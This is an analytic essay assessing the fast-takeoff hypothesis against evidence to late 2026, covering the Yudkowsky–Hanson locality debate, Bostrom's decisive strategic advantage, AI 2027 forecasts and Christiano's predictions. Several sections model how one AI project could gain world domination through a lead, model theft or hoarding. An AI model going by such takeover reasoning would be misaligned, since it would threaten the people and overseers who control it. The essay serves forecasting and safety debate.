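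In November Epoch AI published Hong's (2026) *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra…*, which reports results for six newer models. None met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's general index of ability. Two of the Claude models did reach a contractor's standard at analysing a data centre. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

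Individual skills can still improve abruptly. Mantell and Stewart note that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. But skills cross the human range at different times, as one would expect from Davidson's objection to the chimpanzee argument.

### What the ladder leaves of the core

The part of claim 5 that compares AI below the threshold to a chimpanzee has failed. Such an AI would be nearly useless, and Christiano agreed that a fast takeoff would then be likely. But AI now completes two-fifths of a set of freelance projects and solves famous problems in mathematics, and it reached this level without an intelligence explosion.

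In 2021 Yudkowsky described existing systems as memorizing vast numbers of shallow patterns, without the deep generality that humans have, and said such systems might be around for a few years before someone achieved that generality. On that account, AI has not reached his threshold, so his claim does not yet apply. The toaster problem is acute here because he gave no measurable sign by which to recognize when AI crosses the threshold. When Christiano asked whether one could compare the rate of AI progress in different years, Yudkowsky said that one obviously couldn't.

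Kokotajlo and Lifland's ladder of milestones avoids this problem and keeps the sharp acceleration. In their forecast, software progress goes from five to 250 times the human pace in eight months, because AI does more and more of the research on its successors and that research keeps producing gains. In the chimpanzee argument, AI leaps because somebody finds a general design, and it needn't improve itself. The ladder therefore keeps both candidates for the core and relies on them more heavily.

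Soares pointed to chimpanzees and humans when he and Bensinger argued that recursive self-improvement was not essential. Kokotajlo and Lifland don't need that comparison because they rely on recursive self-improvement. Each position is coherent, but a defender who gave up both arguments would have no reason to expect AI to advance rapidly, except perhaps spare hardware. Davidson was developing a gradual picture like Christiano's and found that takeoff could still be quick, so his model is not a concession by defenders of the fast-takeoff view.

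### Full automation as the new threshold

The most important threshold is now the full automation of AI research. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, people who expect a fast takeoff think superhuman AI would follow within months, and then, within months or even days, technologies that would have taken people centuries to develop. People who expect a slow takeoff also foresee accelerating growth, but only once machines can also do the physical work of making chips and robots. They think this would take years. Many sceptics expect automated science to change rather little.

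AI has not crossed this threshold. Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research in August 2026, but people still decided what was worth studying. Even measurements of how much the newest models help are based on people working with them. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours to make a training script run faster with a randomly assigned AI model. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. That makes them 1.8 times as fast on one task, but it is little evidence of what would happen without people involved.

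Amdahl's law gives reason to expect a sharp change when the last human work is automated, since the limit on the speed-up disappears only when people do none of the work. Christiano expected a smoother change, arguing that people will be adding little to a process by the time they leave it altogether, because companies will already have arranged the work so that it seldom has to wait for them. Companies could test this by measuring how their pace changes as people's share of the work falls from a half to a quarter and then to a tenth.

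Defenders who set the threshold at "full" automation can say it has not been reached as long as one person still approves the experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave up some of this protection by attaching a number to each milestone. They predict that software progress will go five times as fast once an AI meets their definition of a superhuman coder. If such an AI arrives and progress goes only one and a half times as fast, they will have been wrong about that step, even if people are still choosing the experiments.

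## The assumption of one secret project

Claim 6 is about who makes the leap: one project, working in secret, gets there first and keeps the gains from spreading to its rivals. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, people in a 2011 debate between the two men often pictured this as a brain in a box in a basement. The picture combines three claims:

- A small team gets there first.
- Outsiders don't know what the team has.
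- The gains stay with the team, which is the claim of locality.

Each can be true without the others. The Manhattan Project was secret, but it employed more than 100,000 people, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the United States did.

Hanson opened the 2008 debate, in posts that he and Yudkowsky later collected, by presenting this scenario as a business plan. He imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools are each useful for improving the others. UberTool keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can suddenly expand and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

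The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to make tools for making better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But its tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky attributed the difference between Engelbart and human brains, which did take over the world, to how quickly each one's output fed into its next round of work.

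### Designs too different to share

Even a strong feedback loop won't keep gains within one project if rivals can copy them. Yudkowsky thought rivals couldn't copy them, because AI designs differ too much.

Suppose two AIs see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further knowledge on it. He argued that even if the same programmers wrote both AIs, their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language". AIs with different designs would have even more trouble trading what they had learned. In 2008 nobody bought ready-made knowledge to plug into a new AI program, because it was easier to let the program learn from raw examples.

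Yudkowsky thought that improvements to an AI's code would be just as hard to trade. An AI can change its own code far more easily than it can adapt the change for an AI that runs on different code. AIs able to adapt one another's improvements would understand AI well enough to do their own research, and he doubted that many such AIs would exist before a takeoff began. Each AI would therefore keep its own improvements and the further gains they led to.

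### Designs that converge

Hanson thought the variety was temporary. He wrote that new technologies usually appear in a very wide range of styles and then converge on one that later seems obvious. Steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes were among the styles that lost. Visionaries tend to build incompatible systems, but commercial developers try much harder to match standards and share parts. Hanson also believed that AI would need an enormous stock of knowledge, so he expected groups that shared knowledge to beat loners who started from scratch. Improvements would then spread, and the AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy would grow together, perhaps very quickly.

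Hanson listed about fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the others, and Yudkowsky accepted them all and suggested more. The gap is larger, for example, when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and smaller when information leaks and competitors share standards. Hanson noted that our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form, while the pioneers of farming and industry gained a much smaller advantage over their rivals. He attributed their smaller advantage mainly to information leaking more easily by then. The remaining disagreement was over how much information would leak from an AI project.

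### How long a lead has to be

Even leaked information takes time to spread, so the leading project might win before the information reaches its rivals. Bostrom examined this possibility in *Superintelligence*, asking when a project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough for complete world domination.

His answer depends on how the length of the lead compares with the length of the takeoff. If takeoff lasts days and the runner-up is months behind, the leader finishes before any other project begins its own takeoff. If takeoff lasts decades, a lead of months hardly matters and several projects advance together. Either outcome is possible for takeoffs of intermediate length. *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's summary of the chapter, reports that a project that reached strong superintelligence months before anyone else might have enough time to deal with every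 potential rival.

In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace (2014) led an online discussion of the chapter. One estimate there was that a team with a $1 billion budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. That would have raised its output to $10 trillion, about an eighth of the world's. Christiano commented that even this was a modest fraction, and that a thousandfold gain in productivity would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He thought somebody was more likely to confiscate a dominant company's assets by force than the company was to get away with seizing everyone else's.

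Another participant objected that a project could control the world without outproducing it. A few hundred Spaniards, for example, conquered the Aztec and Inca empires, although other participants gave much of the credit to disease and local allies. Grace argued that before Bostrom's crossover, when most of a project's improvement still comes from the rest of the world, the rest of the world is probably improving about as fast as the project.

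### A scorecard from 2023

In 2023 the LessWrong writer 1a3orn reviewed the 700 pages of the debate to see whose predictions had done better. To avoid cherry-picking predictions, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* draws only on this collection, which covers 2008 to 2013, and scores only those on which strong evidence had since appeared. It scores each prediction by whose followers would have been more surprised by what happened.

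| Prediction, as Yudkowsky would put it | Better prediction |
|---|---|
| Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand, is not a promising route to AI | Yudkowsky |
| AI will arrive before computer simulations of scanned human brains | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| AIs will not easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson |
| Improvements in one AI project will do little for others | Hanson |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson |
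| The right design matters more than accumulated human knowledge | Unclear |
| Simple designs will generalize very widely | Unclear, and Yudkowsky may not have predicted it |

1a3orn judged that Hanson had done a little better overall, but thought a reader who weighted the topics differently could call it a tie or a clear win for Hanson.

Both verdicts about sharing bear directly on locality. By 2023 nearly all leading AI systems were neural networks, and most used one design, the transformer. An improvement to it helped with speech, images and text. Developers routinely took what one network had learned and used it in another, and could sometimes merge two networks by averaging their numerical weights.

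Some readers thought these points should have gone to Yudkowsky. They argued that averaging works only for networks with a common starting point, and that companies still train most large models from scratch. Others thought 1a3orn had been too kind to Hanson, since someone who admired Cyc was unlikely to have expected a single network to learn so many skills from raw text. One reader remarked that a prediction may have been no more testable than astrology if people still argue about how it turned out.

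Two finished models can't easily combine what they know, as the critics say. But a takeoff depends on better ways of building AI, and those have spread from project to project much as Hanson expected. Yudkowsky could answer that he meant AIs exchanging changes to their own code, and that human researchers spread these improvements. He would be right, but this doesn't help the case for locality, because a rival gains just as much whoever spreads the improvement.

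### The gaps between developers in 2026

Several companies are now close to the front. Mantell and Stewart reported in October that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were tied for first on Epoch AI's general index of ability with 169 points, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174 in November. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that on a different index a model from the Chinese company Moonshot scored 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 with 58.

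On 4 November Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the numbers that make up the trained network, so anyone with enough chips can run it. Open-weight models give a rough idea of how quickly abilities spread beyond the companies that first reach them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available proprietary model first matched each open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights and 93 days behind on 3 December, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December.

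The gap in hacking ability looks wider. In October, Epoch AI published Barry's estimate, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open model tested, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between two OpenAI models that had scored 157 in March and 162 in April. Some of these scores come from only a few tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested slightly older models and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

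How far a model appears to lag behind the leaders depends on the test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at finding known security flaws, although Barry's broader measure puts it half a year behind the leaders. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for a test they have seen, so the private figures are probably the better guide.

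### What remains secret

The leading projects are publicly known because they sell their models, but outsiders know much less about the newest ones. Raschka notes that companies may have reached a given score earlier with a private model, in which case the true gaps are longer than the measured ones. For example, OpenAI was restricting internal work on Astra in early August but didn't release GPT-6 Astra until September.

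Security concerns can lengthen the delay. Axios reported in August that some American companies were slowing their releases for this reason. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that in June the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to citizens, and that Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. A government that can do this knows a good deal about the projects, so it would be hard for a project to take over the world unnoticed.

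Keeping a model private also makes it harder to copy. A developer can copy a stronger model by distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger one's output. Text has turned out to be a good enough common language for AIs with different internal concepts, which Yudkowsky's example of the apple didn't allow for. But a rival can't distil a model it can't use.

American companies have accused Chinese ones of relying on distillation, and have tightened their defences against it. In 佘 (2026), *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a Chinese commentator argues that Kimi K3.1 Pro's progress since then shows that Chinese models don't depend on distillation. The argument is only suggestive, because Moonshot could have collected text before the defences were tightened, or got round them. If it is right, though, blocking distillation won't keep an ability local for long, because rivals can develop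 it independently.

### How a lead of months could become decisive

A project could win even if its rivals were only months behind. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued this in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He was answering the objection that it is unrealistic for one AI to improve explosively by itself, and he replied that a project could gain a decisive advantage even if many projects improved together.

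He puts a sufficient lead at between 0.3 and three years, assuming AI makes technology advance 10 to 100 times as fast. Three years at ten times the old pace, or 0.3 years at a hundred times, would bring as much progress as thirty years did before. A country with weapons thirty years more advanced than its enemies' would usually win.

*The free world must prevail*, in Situational Awareness, makes a similar claim about countries, predicting that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. This version of the claim drops the small team and keeps only the importance of being first.

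The growth equation for AI software shows how a fixed lead in time can become a large lead in ability. Suppose two companies have equal numbers of chips and follow the same path, one three months behind the other, without learning from each other. Take λ = 1 and r = 2, and suppose the first doubling after AI takes over the research lasts six months. If t is the number of months since the leader automated its research, the leader's software level is:

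A = 1 / (1 − t / 20.485)²

The follower's level is the leader's from three months before.

| Months since the leader automated research | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.5 times |
| 12 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 1.8 times |
| 18 | 68 | 14 | 4.9 times |
| 20 | 1,780 | 35 | 52 times |

The follower is three months behind throughout, but those three months contain more and more progress. If software had kept doubling every six months, the leader's advantage would have stayed at 1.4 times. With r = 0.7, it would have shrunk from 1.4 times in month 6 to 1.2 times in month 20.

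The numbers measure how much AI work a company gets from its chips, and 52 times as much is short of the 10,000-fold productivity gain from the 2014 discussion. In this model, the leader's advantage reaches 10,000 less than a day before the formula gives an infinite result, and nobody should trust the formula that close to that point. A decisive lead would therefore have to come from something other than output, such as a new weapon or control of other people's computers. A company 52 times ahead in AI research might develop something like that first, but the calculation can't show that it would.

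### Copying, job moves and theft

The table assumes that nothing leaks. Kokotajlo expected the leader to hoard its innovations, and accepted that his argument fails if leaks speed up tenfold or more.

Suppose automated research goes ten times as fast, so that software doubles every 18 days instead of every six months. A rival that needs 90 days to copy an improvement is then five doublings behind, and the leader has a 32-fold advantage. If copying also becomes ten times as fast, the rival is nine days behind, which is half a doubling, and the leader's advantage is 1.4-fold, the same as before research sped up. So a lead grows only if research speeds up more than copying does.

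AI would speed up some leaks more than others. Researchers who change employers take their ideas with them, but AI does little to shorten a job search. If a move takes three months, the ideas are five doublings old when they arrive. Distillation can go as fast as computers allow, provided the leader sells access to its best model. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that rivals may be unable to copy the gains from training a model directly on feedback from the company's own users.

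Theft would do the most damage to a lead. In month 18 of the example, a follower who stole the leader's model would go from 14 to 68 in a day. The stolen model would also be an AI researcher, so the thief could use it to keep making improvements. Since the two companies have equal numbers of chips, the leader would have no advantage left. Between real rivals, the one with more chips would still be ahead. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in a November issue of *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China. With identical models, American companies together could therefore run about seven times as many copies as Chinese ones.

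A company that keeps its best model to itself also gives up sales that would help pay for chips. It might do so for a few months if it expected to win within that time, but a slower takeoff would make hoarding very expensive.

### Which of the three claims failed

The claim that a small team will reach superintelligence first is refuted for language models, because every leading model has needed more computing power than a small team could pay for. Each advance so far has made it less likely that a small project will overtake the largest developers, though a defender may say this is still possible because nobody has reached superintelligence yet. For the brain-like AI that Byrnes expects, the claim can't be tested yet, because nobody has built it.

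The assumption of secrecy has been refuted in its original form, since the public knows which projects lead and can use most of their models. The weaker claim that the best model at any moment is probably private still looks true.

Locality, the claim that one project's gains would stay with that project, is harder to judge. Yudkowsky wrote that improvements would stay put if takeoff came in a world like that of 2008, where every project had an incompatible design. Designs have since converged and methods have spread, so his mechanism is refuted. He also doubted that many AIs would be able to do AI research before a takeoff began, but models from more than one company now do part of it. Whether gains would stay local during a takeoff is still untested, because no takeoff has begun. Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research in August, so Grace's point still applies and most of the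 improvement comes from elsewhere.

None of this contradicts either candidate for the core. If improvements spread among five companies, AI can still improve AI, and the returns to intelligence can still be high. The five might advance faster than one company alone, because each could build on the others' discoveries.

In 2008, Yudkowsky imagined a community of AIs that traded all their improvements with one another. He wrote that "The humans are not out of the woods", since human brains could use none of the improvements, and compared people to a country that nobody can invest in and that can't adopt any new technology. Without locality he would have to give up the word FOOM, but he had said before any prediction failed that the danger didn't depend on locality.

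The failures should still make him lose some confidence in the core. He expected a small team to win because he thought a few deep insights would be enough, so on that claim he resembles Ben. On locality he resembles Ann, because he argued for it mainly from the incompatibility of AI designs, which has little to do with how powerful intelligence is. Defenders who now rely on a lead of months also need r to be well above 1, because when r is below 1 the leader's advantage shrinks even if nothing leaks.

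## Whether the revisions predicted anything new

Defenders of the fast-takeoff view now appeal to copies of a trained AI instead of idle computers, a series of milestones instead of a single human-level threshold, and a lead of a few months instead of a secret project. On Lakatos's account, the value of these revisions depends on what they predict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides his test into two parts. A programme makes theoretical progress if its new theory solves the old problem and makes new, independently testable predictions. It makes empirical progress if at least one of those predictions comes true. A programme can therefore pass the theoretical part years before anyone can judge the empirical part.

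Lakatos later relaxed his idea of a novel prediction, following a suggestion from his colleague Elie Zahar. Under the original rule, Einstein earned no credit for explaining the drift in Mercury's orbit, because astronomers had known about it for decades. Zahar proposed that a known fact should also count if nobody had devised the core to explain it. This change helps the fast-takeoff view little. The known fact that best supports the view is the leap from chimpanzees to humans, and Yudkowsky used that leap to build it, so any credit has to come from forecasts.

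### The dated forecasts of AI 2027

The forecast closest to the hard core is about how much AI speeds up AI research, which *AI 2027* expresses as a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means the leading company makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier accounts for the time researchers spend waiting for experiments. It covers only progress from better algorithms, which is about half of AI progress in the scenario, and leaves out gains from more computing power.

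Greenblatt's formula, in which progress rises with research labour to the power 0.55, gives a rough idea of how demanding these forecasts are. With compute unchanged, AI would have to make research labour about 2.1 times as productive (1.5^(1/0.55)) to reach a multiplier of 1.5.

| Date | Multiplier forecast in *AI 2027* | Gain in labour productivity it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | 2.1 times |
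| End of 2026 | 1.9 | 3.2 times |
| January 2027 | 3 | 7.4 times |
| March 2027 | 4 | 12 times |
| Mid-2027 | 10 | 66 times |

The steepest part of the curve is still to come. Labour would have to become another 20 times as productive between the end of 2026 and mid-2027.

AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario twice. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that the world was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A plain average of the 15 forecasts gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, so the group averaged by category instead. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70–90%. Research speed lagged behind the other measures both times.

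This measure lagged mainly because AI Futures Project had started from too high a figure. After it published the scenario in April 2025, METR reported a randomized trial in which experienced programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. AI Futures Project then lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping in early 2025. In a comment on the February grading, AI Futures Project (2026) explained that its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of that year. On this measure, progress was running most of a year behind the scenario.

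In July, METR (2026) reported many credible claims that AI had begun to speed up algorithmic progress, but said the size of the effect was hard to tell. Most tests of AI research ability have no human score for comparison, or have one only for eight or 40 hours of work. Spending on agents has risen sharply. OpenAI reported that its median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day by mid-August, and Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users reach $23,000. But these figures measure spending rather than research output, which is what the forecast is about.

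The August update cites several estimates of how much AI speeds up work. A METR study of programmers found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff surveyed in April gave an average estimate of 4 times for coding. Greenblatt estimated 1.7 times for research labour as a whole, which his formula converts into a multiplier of 1.34, below the 1.5 forecast for early 2026.

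METR's October assessment of Anthropic is more favourable. A doubling of speed with 80% of the gain due to AI means that AI multiplied the speed of total progress by 1.8. Tadepalli's correction lowers AI's share to 44% and the multiplier to about 1.4. If algorithms supplied half of the earlier progress and nothing else sped up, algorithmic progress must have tripled in speed to double the total. The same two shares then give multipliers of 2.6 and 1.9 for algorithmic progress.

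The forecast of 1.9 for the end of 2026 is inside this range, but so are 1.5 and 2.5. The range would shift downward if Anthropic was partly catching up on gains from reasoning models, as nostalgebraist suspects. The forecast may well prove right, but it is too early to count it as a success.

### Forecasts that others shared

*AI 2027* has done better on other subjects, but these successes are weak evidence about the hard core. Its forecasts for 2025 and 2026 relied heavily on extending straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. The effects of AI-driven research become large only in 2027. Anyone who extended the same trends could have made most of the forecasts we can now check, whatever they thought about takeoff.

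| Forecast | Outcome | What others expected |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Forecasters in a survey expected 88% by the end of 2025, when the score was 81% |
| The leading company's annualized revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | About $20 billion | The same forecasters guessed about half of the leading companies' combined revenue |
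| A public model takes 10²⁷ operations to train by late 2025 | The largest known run in mid-2026 took half as many | Fivefold yearly growth from GPT-4 would have given more |
| The leader is three to nine months ahead of its American rivals | Zero to two months | Hanson expected improvements to spread |

The score in the first row depends on who does the scoring. *Checking in on AI-2027* gives the same model 80%, probably because it counts a version that makes several attempts and submits the best one. It also notes that a newer model scored 82% in late September, so progress was only slightly behind the forecast. The survey forecasters were too optimistic about this test as well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes their survey as a way to track something like the worldview behind *AI 2027*.

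The scenario beat ordinary opinion most clearly on revenue. When one of its authors discussed the grading on the website Second Thoughts, revenue was still ahead of forecast, and the leading company's market value had caught up with its forecast. But high revenue before a takeoff is hardly a prediction of FOOM. Yudkowsky thought AI might transform the world before it had much effect on the economy, while Christiano expected the revenue to come first.

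The scenario did worse on politics. In it, China's government begins merging the country's AI projects in mid-2026, which apparently hasn't happened. The authors call their forecast of public attention to AI their biggest error.

### Christiano's predictions of 2022

In 2022, in reply to Soares and Bensinger's essay on recursive self-improvement, Christiano listed what he expected and invited them to disagree:

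- AI that improves AI will do ordinary programming and research, mostly by trying many things in small steps.
- The most powerful systems will come from large laboratories that spend at least hundreds of millions of dollars on computing power.
- Usefulness will improve along fairly smooth trend lines, with no odd behaviour near a critical threshold.
- By the time AI doubles the pace of AI research, similar systems will produce at least hundreds of billions of dollars a year of value in other fields. His median was about $1 trillion.

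The first two forecasts have come true. Agents at OpenAI write code, monitor training runs and fix bugs, much as junior researchers do, and every leading model comes from a company with an enormous budget. The forecast about laboratories was fairly safe by 2022, when well-funded companies were already building the largest models, but it still contradicted the small-team picture that Yudkowsky had defended in 2008.

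The trend lines have been smooth except for one marked bend. METR measures the length of coding tasks that AI can complete by how long they take a person. That length used to double every seven months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, it has doubled about every three and a half months since 2024, which raises yearly growth from 3.3-fold to about tenfold. Christiano didn't predict the bend, but it doesn't look like a feedback loop passing a critical point either, because it came when developers taught models to reason at length, and agents were then too weak to do much research.

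The prediction about money is the boldest and the most useful for comparing the two views. If AI can double the speed of AI research while the rest of the economy hardly uses it, a takeoff could surprise nearly everyone. But people will have had plenty of warning if AI is already earning hundreds of billions in other industries by then.

Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months. Three companies of that size would bring in $150 billion. Christiano meant value, which normally exceeds what customers pay, so his lower figure may already be right. His median of $1 trillion looks too high if AI has already doubled the pace of research at Anthropic. If the multiplier is nearer 1.4, the moment he described hasn't come, and revenue still has time to grow.

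Christiano's successes don't count against the idea that AI will improve AI, because he believes it too. He accepts much of the hard core but disputes the protective belt. He wrote that well before any takeoff, each improvement would lead to more than one further improvement, so k in the reactor analogy would already be above 1. Progress would be slow by human standards but accelerating. He thought a fast takeoff, as he defined it, had a reasonable chance of happening, but that one that took weeks or came from a small team was very unlikely.

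*AI 2027* is much closer to his view than earlier fast-takeoff accounts were. The leading company in its scenario is huge, earns a great deal of money and automates coding before the rest of research. When these predictions come true, defenders of fast takeoff can't claim them as novel, because their rival had published much the same ones three years earlier.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer a better rival to the hard core. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published in the same month as *AI 2027*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and firms to change how they work. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they had to redesign their factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor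 expect AI's large economic effects to take decades too, even if methods improve quickly.

A reader of the essay in 2025 would have expected AI to do much better on tests than at work, and Epoch AI's unsuccessful attempt to automate its own staff's work supports this. The slow spread of AI through the economy also fits. OpenAI's $50 billion is about 0.05% of world output. But OpenAI's revenue grew about two and a half times in a year, and AI now writes most of Anthropic's code. Programming may be a special case, because programmers can test code easily and the companies that build the tools are also their most enthusiastic users.

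Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that AI would far outperform trained people at many real-world tasks, as it does at chess. AI has recently solved a run of problems in mathematics, which seems to count against their view. They could answer that mathematics resembles chess, since a computer can check a proof. This is reasonable, partly because they named two harder tests in advance: forecasting events such as elections, and persuading people to act against their own interests. But if AI also overtakes people at programming and chip design, and their followers call each of these fields a special case, the sceptics will also be revising their view to fit each result without predicting anything new.

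The essay and *AI 2027* agree about most of what anyone could have observed by late 2026. Both allow for rapidly rising test scores, unreliable agents and an economy that looks much as it did before. They disagree about what happens once AI does nearly all AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expect limits in the outside world to hold back AI's effects even then. The evidence so far doesn't clearly favor either view.

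### Whose version to score

When asked for predictions in 2022, Soares told Christiano that he found it easier to guess how a particular system would do on a particular task than to forecast the field. He explained that his near-term expectations did not strongly favor any particular outcome. This answer was honest, but it left very little that later events could confirm. A defender in the same exchange did offer one general expectation, that an AI able to do astrophysics as well as people could also do biochemistry. AI has done better at mathematics than at writing research articles for Epoch AI, which were mediocre. That gap makes the expectation less likely to be right, although mathematics is not an experimental science.

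Kokotajlo has a much better record. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote a scenario covering the years to 2026. According to *AI 2027*, he correctly predicted training runs costing $100 million, American controls on chip exports, and AI that improves its answers by reasoning in steps and using more computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that someone who missed the date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years.

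These are the best candidates for novel predictions that any defender of fast takeoff has made. But they came from thinking about what happens as companies scale up language models, and someone who expected no takeoff could have made them. Under Lakatos's rule against tacking unrelated claims onto a theory, predictions support the core only if they have a real connection to it. Kokotajlo's success is a good reason to take his next forecast seriously, but it isn't evidence that AI will improve itself explosively.

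Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI employee, predicted in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that human-level AI would arrive by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) finds three of his main predictions on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong one was that open models would fade. *How did Leo do?* discusses his forecast that AI revenue would reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026. Shortly before April of that year, the best figure was $60 billion. A comment there lists his successes as the growth of spending, computing power and general ability, which are again extensions of existing trends.

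*AI 2027* can be checked against more than one date. The scenario uses 2027 because its authors thought that was the single most likely year, but their medians were later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, for example, was 2030. AI progress is behind the scenario's schedule but may be slightly ahead of Lifland's forecast. Either comparison is fair, as long as nobody switches to Lifland's date only after the scenario's has passed.

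| Version | What it predicted that rivals did not | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | A small project leaps ahead on modest hardware and keeps its gains | Failed for language models, with no dated replacement |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Human-level AI by 2027, while open models fade | Wrong about open models, otherwise undecided |
| Byrnes, 2025 | A new kind of AI becomes superintelligent with little computing power or further research | Nobody can test it yet |
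| *AI 2027* | Research goes three times as fast in January 2027 and ten times as fast by mid-year | Due within months |

Yudkowsky's version has been degenerating since 2008, in the sense that its followers revised it after failures and the revisions haven't led to any successful predictions. The version in *AI 2027* has made theoretical progress, because it gives dates and numbers that most rivals would reject, but it hasn't yet made empirical progress that can clearly be credited to the hard core. Critics and defenders can therefore both be right if the critics are judging only Yudkowsky and the defenders only Kokotajlo.

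### When "it has not begun" is an excuse

Critics complain that defenders can always explain away steady improvement in AI by saying that today's systems are not the kind they meant, or that takeoff has not begun.

Defenders of the fast-takeoff view are sometimes right to say that takeoff has not begun. It has not begun by Christiano's test of world output, for example, and his followers can't object when defenders use that test. The lack of growth may even count against Christiano's view, since he expected powerful AI to transform the economy some years before extremely powerful AI arrived. If superintelligence came in 2028 and the economy looked ordinary until then, the takeoff would count as fast by his definition.

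A condition is fair if defenders state it before the result is known, outsiders can tell when it has been met, and defenders accept what follows. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* shows how to set one for someone else's forecast. It lists several things that Anthropic's predicted AI should be able to do, including almost all AI research. If AI obviously can't do any of them by the start of July 2027, Redwood Research will consider the prediction clearly false. Redwood Research expects that outcome, and thinks AI might instead roughly double the speed of research engineering.

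The AI Futures Project has committed itself to a curve. Its next milestone, the automated coder, arrives when a leading company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding twice as fast, that the gain above 1 was doubling every five months, and that the milestone would need a 20-fold speed-up. We can work out what this implies:

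1. The gain above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings.
2. At five months each, these take 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in spring 2028.
3. On the way, coding should be three times as fast in January 2027 and five times as fast in June.
4. To arrive by March 2027, when *AI 2027* has its superhuman coder, the gain would have to double about every seven weeks.

If coding at the leading companies is still only twice as fast next summer, Kokotajlo will have been wrong, whether or not anyone thinks takeoff has begun. But estimates of the present speed-up range from 1.04 to 4 times, so a defender could hide a failed prediction by choosing a favorable survey.

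The group has also changed how it predicts when the automated coder will arrive. It used to rely on METR's task lengths, and now gives more weight to the speed-up in coding. It had a good reason to change, since nobody knew what task length would correspond to an automated coder. Kokotajlo was struck that three different methods gave nearly the same date. But he had guessed the inputs to all three, and the group acknowledges that it may have unconsciously leaned towards its existing views.

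A randomized trial supported lowering the estimate for early 2025. The change could also look like an excuse, but Mayo's test is whether there is positive evidence for such a change. One author remarked that the correction arguably made the scenario's grade unfairly harsh, but the group kept the poor grade.

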